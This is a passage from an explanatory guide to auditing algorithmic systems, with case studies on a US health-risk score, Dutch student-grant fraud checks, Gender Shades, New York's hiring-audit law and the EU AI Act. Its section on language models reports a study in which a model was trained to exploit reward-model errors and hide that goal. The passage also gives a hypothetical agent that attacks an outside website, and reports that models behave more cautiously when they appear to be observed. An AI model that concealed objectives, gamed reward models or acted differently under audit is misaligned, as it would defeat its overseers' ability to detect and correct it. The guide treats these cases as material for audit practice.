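At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health, since people who see doctors less often may receive fewer of them, but blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

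The score was meant to predict spending, and a check against spending showed almost no problem. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the disparity, which came from the developers' choice to predict spending.

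Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to measure how this affected patients. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance, so 46.5% measures the disparity but doesn't estimate what a better model would achieve. In a second experiment, which is more useful for that, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those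 it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

They also tested whether doctors corrected for the fault, since an owner may argue that a human makes the final decision. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%. An auditor should run this comparison wherever an owner relies on human oversight, because it needs only the scores, the final decisions and some measure of what each person needed.

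The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%.

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

The Netherlands pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the student-grant agency, DUO, used a simple set of rules to help decide whom to check. The rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher. Staff then reviewed the list by hand, following written instructions, and chose whom to investigate. An inspector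 usually visited the student's address.

In 2023 journalists reported that students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases over repayment. Students won one case in four, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. But Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that investigators had relied on surnames and estimates because nobody had hard figures on students' origins.

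Statistics Netherlands filled this gap by supplying group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, on the origins of more than 300,000 students. The auditors did not receive any individual student's origin. The non-profit Algorithm Audit compared the totals at each step of the process and published the results in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The table gives the addendum's figures for 2014, the last year in which university and vocational students could all receive the grant. A student counts as having a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

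| Step in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Received a high risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. They were three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

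The rules didn't use origin, but two of the three facts they used acted as proxies for it. Of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, more than 40% had a non-European background, compared with 11.1% of those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Vocational education was similarly linked to a non-European background. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and so received fewer points for youth. An auditor could have found all this before the first home visit, since the comparison requires only data on the students' characteristics and origins.

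Most of the disparity came from staff selection rather than the rules, so testing only the score would have missed it. Among students with the same high rating, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and did not investigate how the difference arose. It suggests that the written instructions may have contributed, for instance by excluding student houses from visits.

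The last two rows of the table are the hardest to interpret. By the table's figures, inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings among students with a non-European background largely to excessive checking. More checks do produce more findings, but they don't explain the higher rate per visit.

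It would still be wrong to conclude that these students broke the rules more often, because staff chose whom to visit in ways nobody has fully explained, and inspectors may have judged similar rooms differently. DUO also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, but the samples were too small to settle the question. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, which offers some reassurance but doesn't show that the original findings were equally sound.

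Algorithm Audit's breakdown of the selected students by risk level adds up to 3,180, rather than 2,810. Visits that never took place probably explain the difference, since the data had a separate category for them.

The government apologised in March 2024, before the new figures arrived, and later announced €61 million in compensation. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Privacy-Web (2024) adds that DUO never evaluated how the algorithm worked, which might have revealed the fault during that decade.

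Most auditors can't get data on origin from a national statistics office. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore asked, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, whether an auditor could have found the problem without such data. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most. It then uses a fifth of the records, set aside beforehand, to check the differences between clusters.

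For 2014 it produced three clusters. In one, 50% of the students had a high rating, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. That cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. Holstege and colleagues later used the national statistics to estimate that 41% of its members had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the cluster with the fewest high ratings.

The software grouped students by the same three facts that DUO's rules used, so it was bound to find clusters with different scores, which makes the result less impressive. An auditor could learn from the clusters that vocational students living near their parents deserved a closer look, but somebody still had to ask who those students were and find the answer in outside data or from people who knew them.

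### How many records a finding needs

DUO had almost a quarter of a million recipients in 2014, but most auditors have far fewer records. Return to the county office, and suppose the auditor has records of 2,000 honest applicants. Of the 200 who are disabled, the system wrongly flagged 24, a false alarm rate of 12%. Of the other 1,800, it flagged 144, or 8%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The gap is four percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, the auditor calculates its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples of this size:

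√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,800) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.7 points either way, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 8.7 points. The system may treat disabled applicants much worse or treat both groups the same.

With ten times the records and the same two rates, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 to 5.5 points. The auditor could then say with some confidence that a gap exists. But if the baseline allows a gap of up to five points, the auditor still couldn't quite tell from 20,000 records whether the system passes. An auditor who knows the tolerance in advance can calculate how many records the test will need and should do so before promising a verdict.

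Extra records narrow the interval most when they come from the smaller group. If the office found ten times as many records of non-disabled applicants and no more of disabled ones, the interval would still run from about −0.5 to 8.5. Searching the archive for records of another few hundred disabled applicants would be a much better use of a week.

Deleting logs therefore limits what an auditor can prove. Suppose the county's system has run for 40 months, but the office deletes its logs after four months. If applications arrived at a steady rate, the office has deleted nine-tenths of the evidence, which could have turned a suspicion into a finding. The auditor can't report that the gap is proven or that the system treats both groups alike, although an owner may be tempted to read "no significant difference" as meaning the latter. A fair report would give both rates and the interval, and explain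 why the interval is so wide.

### People nobody investigated

The calculation assumed that the auditor knew all 2,000 applicants were honest. In practice, the office learns whether applicants were honest only by investigating them, and it mostly investigates people with high scores.

Suppose the system flagged 30 disabled applicants, and investigators cleared 24 of them and confirmed fraud by six. Nobody checked the 176 disabled applicants the system didn't flag. If all 176 were honest, the false alarm rate is 24 out of 200 honest applicants, or 12%. If ten of them were committing fraud, it is 24 out of 190, or 12.6%. The missing outcomes make little difference here because fraud is rare.

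The share of fraud that the system misses depends on how many of the 176 committed fraud. If none did, the system caught all six cases. If ten did, it missed ten of 16 cases, or about 63%. The records fit both possibilities equally well. An office that says its system "catches fraud" may not know how much it misses, and the auditor can't find out from the office's files.

The same gap affects comparisons between groups. If the office checks one group more often, it will find more fraud there, even when both groups are equally honest. A new model trained on those findings may direct still more investigators to the same group.

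Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often don't establish the true diagnosis for every patient once a system is in use. Auditors may then have to rely on reports of harm and comments from staff, which will miss errors that nobody noticed.

The best solution is to investigate a random sample of people, whatever their scores, using investigators who can't see the scores. The sample must be large enough to give a useful estimate. If 300 random checks find nine cases of fraud, the rate in the sample is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 5.6%. Comparing two groups would take many more checks. Since most people in the sample will be honest, the office should keep paying them while it checks.

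### Testing language models

Language models are harder to audit than a fraud-scoring system, which gives a single output that an auditor can compare with a ruling. A language model can produce any text, so the auditor may have no list of errors to start from. The model may also have learned to hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, studied whether auditors could find such a fault without knowing what it was. They first deliberately created one in a language model. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers trained their language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to recipes that contain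 chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes, and it began to exploit others that were described only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer), and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

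The successful teams searched the training data and tried prompts meant to reveal concealed behaviour. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

This is a reason to ask for more access than Liu and colleagues consider necessary for a medical system. In the hip audit, the auditor could compare each output with a known diagnosis. The four teams had to discover which behaviour was wrong, and the training documents described it. But one failed team is weak evidence about the value of access, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, which might not be documented so clearly. The study's design is its most reusable part, because anyone who plans to rely on an audit team could plant a known fault in a test system and see whether the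 team finds it.

After an incident, an auditor can replay it with one condition changed. Suppose an AI agent attacks an outside company's website during a security test, and its developer suggests that the agent mistook the company for part of the test. The auditor could repeat the task in a sealed environment with a copy of the website, and tell the agent that the company is real and is not part of the test. If attacks became much rarer, that would support the developer's explanation. If they continued at the same rate, the auditor should look for another cause.

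A replay needs many runs both with and without the change, because the same model can act differently each time. It also needs the original instructions, tools and model version, which the system's owner may not have kept. A model may also behave better than in ordinary use if it detects that the replay is a test.

### Whether to build the system at all

A test can show that a system makes unequal errors, but not whether anyone should have built it. Even if DUO had adjusted its rules until every group had the same chance of a visit, the agency would still have needed a justification for sending inspectors to students' homes because of where their parents lived.

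According to Cursor's *State Commission*, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism concluded in 2026 that DUO had not looked hard enough at the alternatives. The commission said the government should stop using data to profile people in its public services and instead check people at random or check everyone. It added that a public body that still wants to use profiling should first show that it is necessary and proportionate.

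Random checks also have a drawback. If a profile does pick out people who break the rules, random selection will disturb more honest people for every case it finds. A test could estimate that difference if someone has checked a large enough random sample. It can't show how many extra visits to honest students would be acceptable in exchange for treating everyone alike.

Kusner and Loftus raise a similar objection to software that predicts crime. A more accurate model won't settle many of the ethical concerns about policing, and it may hide deeper problems, such as officers who have no ties to the neighbourhoods they patrol. They advise particular caution when ethnicity influences almost every piece of information a model could use.

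Some effects also develop too slowly for a test to catch. Diakopoulos points out that certain expectations of a system are hard to measure, or become visible only over a long period. An auditor could count the 2014 home visits, but would find it much harder to measure whether students stopped applying for grants they were entitled to, or whether their younger siblings learned to distrust the agency.

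DUO is working on a new system to detect misuse of the grant, and the education minister has promised an independent review before it goes into use. The reviewers could begin by asking how much misuse random checks would miss.

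## Correcting the system and making findings count

Once an auditor has found a fault, the system owner may do nothing, or may choose the cheapest correction, which may leave the cause in place. For example, the invented county office could accept that 29% of the sampled "fraud" labels were wrong, publish the audit report and keep delaying people's rent money.

### Choosing a correction

The table lists corrections from least to most drastic. Redress comes last because an owner may need to combine it with any of the others.

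| Correction | What it can mend | What it leaves | Earlier decision it reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off or staff instructions | Too many false alarms; staff who treat a score as proof | Wrong labels, and the order in which the system ranks people | Which errors matter most |
| Restricted use | Harm in places or groups where the system does badly | The fault itself; the excluded cases need another procedure | Who the system is for |
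| Retraining | Outdated patterns; groups with too few examples | A bad proxy, which the new model will learn again | Which cases to include in the data |
| New target or new data | A proxy that misrepresents need or guilt | Misuse by staff; objections to the purpose | Which quantity to predict |
| Withdrawal | All further harm from the system | Past harm; any faults in whatever replaces it | Whether to build the system at all |
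| Redress | Some of the harm to individuals | The system, if nothing else changes | The decisions about those individuals |

A new cut-off can help many people without making the system fairer. In the county example, the system wrongly flagged 24 of 200 honest disabled applicants and 144 of 1,800 other honest applicants. Suppose that raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 halves both numbers. The office would then spare 84 honest people a delay, and the gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful flags would shrink from four percentage points to two. But honest disabled applicants would still be 1.5 times as likely as other honest applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the office would probably miss more fraud. Whether the change satisfies the baseline depends on whether the baseline limits the gap or the ratio.

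Restricting a system works only if staff can recognise the excluded cases beforehand. For instance, a hospital could send X-rays of visibly abnormal hips straight to a specialist because a radiographer can spot them. The county couldn't exclude "people whose files resemble wrongly labelled ones" because its staff had no way to recognise those files beforehand.

A model retrained on newer files with the same faulty labels will repeat the same mistakes, so the county would have to relabel its files according to the final rulings. If it had 6,000 "fraud" files, checking them at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, which helps explain why an owner might prefer to move the cut-off. The maker of the American health-risk score had an easier job when it tried replacing spending with a mixture of health and cost, because it already had both kinds of data.

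Collecting new data can also break a different principle. After an audit found that IBM's face analysis made many more errors on darker-skinned women, the company built a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces. It took the pictures from Flickr, where people had shared them under open licences without knowing they would end up in a facial recognition dataset. An auditor who recommends more data should therefore add conditions on how the owner gets it.

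The task remains after a system is withdrawn. If the county switches off its scores, caseworkers will still have to decide whom to investigate, and they may rely on hunches that nobody has tested. The auditor should ask what will replace the system and apply the same baseline to the replacement. The owner should also keep the old logs, because without them it may be impossible to find the people the system harmed.

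Besides a better model, those people need redress, which can include a corrected record, a new decision, back payment, compensation and an apology. The owner should search its own files for the people affected instead of waiting for complaints, since many won't know that a score affected them. If the county passed a "fraud" label to another agency, it also has to get that agency's record corrected. The county can pay five weeks of late rent with interest, but some losses can't be reversed, such as the loss of a flat that now has another tenant.

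### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Researchers rarely check later whether anyone corrected a fault, but they did after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each service classified photographed faces as male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women.

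The companies received the results privately in December 2017, with no company names in the paper, and the named results became public in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference between a service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

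| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

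All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error fell too, so the companies made their services more equal without making them less accurate. They could evidently fix much of the problem quickly once they gave it priority.

Publicity probably contributed to the improvement. Three companies selling similar services had just seen their results compared in the press, and none would have wanted to remain the worst. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence of publicity's effect than it looks. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its technology to the police, and Kairos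 because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had reached at least one of the "unnamed" companies.

The design also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the private warning before it. IBM had updated results ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February 2018, so it must have started some of the work before the public reaction, although it knew that publication was coming. A stronger design would have tested all five companies at the start and publicly named a random subset of them.

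A better score on one test doesn't mean a company has solved the wider problem. The US standards agency NIST later examined 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones. Greater accuracy also doesn't settle whether police should use face analysis. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police without a federal law.

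### Which audits lead to action

Few academic audits have had effects as visible as those of *Gender Shades*. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits had led to documented consequences, such as a fine, a new policy or a change to the system.

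Academic audits tended to stop at measurement, and few included a demand for a particular change. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm. Journalists' audits had the most impact. They helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. Campaigners often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

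These audits all had a specific target and a specific demand. Birhane and colleagues contrast them with an audit of HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned the audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular allegation or remedy. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which discusses these results, an audit needs to state its goal and the problem it addresses, as well as describe its methods.

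Birhane and colleagues also concluded that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication matter more than its timing or the type of auditor. Internal auditors can get involved early but may fail to persuade their own managers. External auditors are easy to ignore, although they can publish freely.

These conclusions call for some caution. For audits outside academia, Birhane and colleagues studied well-known organisations, whose failures are probably harder to find than their successes, and counted even press coverage as an impact, so the study can't show how often a journalist's audit achieves nothing. Academic audits may also take years to have an effect. Still, an auditor loses little by naming the change they want and the person who can make it.

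### What makes a finding binding

Most auditors cannot enforce their findings. As Diakopoulos notes, audits produce information that other people then have to understand and act on. A finding becomes binding when someone can impose a consequence for ignoring it. A regulator can impose a fine, as Britain's data protection authority did when TikTok misused children's data, for £12.7 million. A court can order an agency to stop. A buyer can include a contract term that withholds payment until the supplier fixes a fault, and a company can require a named person outside the product team to approve each new version before it goes live.

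Whichever of these the auditor relies on, an audit needs a standard the system can fail, a duty to correct failures by a set date, and someone who checks. New York City's experience shows that a legal duty to hold an audit doesn't provide any of these three by itself.

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly bias audit for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The City of New York (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for unequal effects on different groups. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long used 0.8 as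 a rough warning line, known as the four-fifths rule. But the city's law doesn't require any particular ratio, so it doesn't oblige an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 to change the tool.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same software, only one may need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of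 those said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This may have been rational, because a violation costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

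Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. They had 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can conceal a low ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and five of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 47 out of 140, or about 34%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. (These numbers are invented and the assumption is extreme, but an audit that leaves out the 40 applicants can't rule it out.)

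Enforcement hasn't made up for these weaknesses. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city department in charge had identified one problem in 32 published audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline were misrouted and never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

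The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although nobody knows whether its human recruiters treat applicants any better.

### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements that a system can fail and backs them with fines. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help public bodies decide who gets benefits. These duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

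A high-risk system already on the market when these duties take effect generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates this with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. The Act's bans, in force since February 2025, apply to both old and new systems.

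A correction can therefore bring an old system under the Act. Training a hiring tool to predict something new would probably count as a substantial modification, while rewriting the leaflet for applicants wouldn't. A new cut-off is harder to classify because it can change the system's accuracy. The prospect of coming under the Act gives the owner of an old system a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected. The auditor should raise this with the owner's lawyers early and record in the report if the owner turns down a correction because of it.

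The original text of the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal would also move the cut-off for older systems. Guidance written before the proposal gives only the 2026 date, so an owner should check the current text of the Act for both the start date and the cut-off.

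General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate timetable. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

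### Outside audits of large AI developers

In the United States, new requirements for outside audits mostly concern the few companies that build the most advanced models. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

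The federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for internal controls, which aren't due until 31 January 2027.

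Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed method for this work either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find, though Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objects to letting Anthropic remove information. He also fears that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. In his experience, even a million documents can be useless to auditors, who mainly need access to people.

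Models may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. The differences were small on average, but an auditor should include some tests that look like ordinary use.

Even a rigorous audit under these arrangements would cover only part of an ethical baseline, because both mainly concern safety and internal controls. A developer could pass even if an employer used its model to reject disabled applicants unfairly, or if the people whose writing was used to train the model had no way to object. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect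 people and "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Writing a finding that someone can follow up

"The office should improve the quality of its data" is a poor finding because nobody could ever show that the office had ignored it. A useful finding names the person who must act, the deadline, the evidence that will count as a correction, and the date of the follow-up audit. The county's finding on fraud labels might look like this:

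| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | In 58 of 200 randomly chosen "fraud" files, the applicant won on appeal or the office had made the mistake |
| Immediate step | Keep paying applicants while investigators check their cases |
| Correction | Relabel the old files by final ruling, then retrain and retest the model |
| Redress | Review all cases with a wrong label and repay any losses from the delay |
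| Person responsible | The head of housing benefit, by name |
| Deadlines | 14 July 2026 for payments; 15 January 2027 for the new model and the case review |
| Evidence | Payment records; at most three wrong labels in a new random sample of 200 files, drawn by the auditor |
| If the office misses a deadline | It switches the scores off until it has finished |
| Follow-up audit | 1 March 2027 |

The limit of three wrong labels allows for chance. Ten errors in a sample of 200 wouldn't show that fewer than 5% of all the office's labels are wrong, because the true rate could easily be 8%. With three errors, the true rate is probably below about 4.3%. It's best to agree on the limit before the office starts relabelling, because afterwards each side will know which number suits it.

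The auditor should run the final test or at least set its rules. When IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. That number wasn't false, but IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini used the same method as the first audit and measured 16.97%. A follow-up should also include some new cases, because owners can tune a system to a test they have already seen.

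In a follow-up audit, the auditor marks each original finding as corrected, partly corrected or not corrected. The auditor should also leave time to look for new faults. The New York City Comptroller did both in a follow-up audit, unrelated to AI, of the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission. The commission had disagreed with two of the three original recommendations and hadn't responded to the third, yet it had carried out all of them. The auditors also found a new compliance problem. An owner's first reply evidently doesn't reliably predict what it will do, so an auditor shouldn't drop a finding just because the owner rejects it.

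Agreeing to an audit's recommendations doesn't guarantee that they will be carried out either. In 2023 the state comptroller criticised how New York City's agencies governed their use of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. For a system that makes decisions every day, a first follow-up within six to twelve months would be more sensible than one after three years, with an earlier check on any step meant to stop immediate harm.

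The follow-up auditor also needs the original report, which may no longer be online. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors in New York were posting each year's audit over the previous one at the same web address, so they began saving permanent copies. Any auditor can do the same on the day of publication, and should keep the test data, the code and the exact version of the baseline with the report.

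## Building an audit into development

A retrospective auditor spends much of their time recovering facts that somebody once knew, such as what "fraud" meant to the people who labelled the files. If an organisation plans its audit before development starts, the development team can record these facts as it works, and the auditor can object to a choice while it is still easy to change.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by a team mostly from Google, sets out a plan for building an audit into development. The auditors work for the company that builds the system, but on a separate team, and they judge each project against the company's published principles.

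### From scoping to the design history file

The framework has five stages. An "artifact", in the third, is any document or record from the development process.

| Stage | Main work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and what similar systems have done elsewhere | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Maps of the people and the system; interview notes; first failure analysis |
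| Collecting artifacts | Gather the team's documents and look for gaps | Checklist of documents; datasheets; model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways listed | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to do | Final risk analysis; plan for fixes; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues follow two imaginary client projects through these stages: a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

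During scoping, the product team submits its project proposal and confirms which principles apply. The auditors ask whom the system is likely to affect and how, but do little work on the system itself at this stage. Independent experts and people from marginalised groups help them, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. One suggested technique is to ask reviewers for a first opinion, then whether they might come to regret it.

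Mapping reveals problems even in the photo booth. A booth that waits for a smile will exclude some autistic people and customers whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. With the abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

If documents are missing at the collection stage, the auditors can tell the team to write them or do it themselves. Each of these documents should carry the date it was actually written. The auditors should also question the numbers they are given. In the photo booth example, Raji and colleagues describe CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs behind the smile detector, as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. These figures are probably reversed, and an auditor who relied on them would ask for more photographs of lighter-skinned people, who probably already make up most of the collection.

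To test the systems, the auditors might show the booth pictures chosen to cause errors and give the abuse tool varied invented profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on fixes. The booth can go ahead once the team has retrained the model on more varied faces and required customers to opt in on the screen. The company may decide to pause or cancel the abuse tool.

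This is the clearest point at which the framework allows for stopping a project, but by then the team has trained a model and a client is waiting for it. A company could also formally decide at the scoping review whether to go ahead. That would have made sense for the abuse tool, because the risk of splitting up families was obvious from the start.

Even scoping may come after the most important choice, which is what to build. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied the stage at which a company picks one idea from many. They designed an exercise in which professionals compared AI concepts side by side, weighing ethical risks along with technical risks, financial risks and the risk that nobody would use the product. The exercise was meant to cover 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. Participants were willing to consider ethics this early, and they agreed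 on ideas with low risks and high benefits. Agreement is harder, though, when an idea already has a budget and a sponsor. Participants also reported that they didn't often brainstorm new products in their ordinary work, so an auditor who wants to influence the choice of project may first have to find out who makes that choice.

American law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which documents every stage of a design, including reviews, tests and changes. Raji and colleagues propose a similar file for algorithms that brings together the outputs in the table, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. In the invented county office, the file would have held the labelling instructions, the reason for the 0.7 cut-off, and either a test of the errors for disabled applicants or a statement that nobody had run one. Device makers have to update their risk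 assessments as they discover new risks, and a file for an AI system should likewise stay open after release so that developers can add new risks to it.

Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and acknowledge that it fits awkwardly with teams that work in short development cycles.

### Scoring harms before they happen

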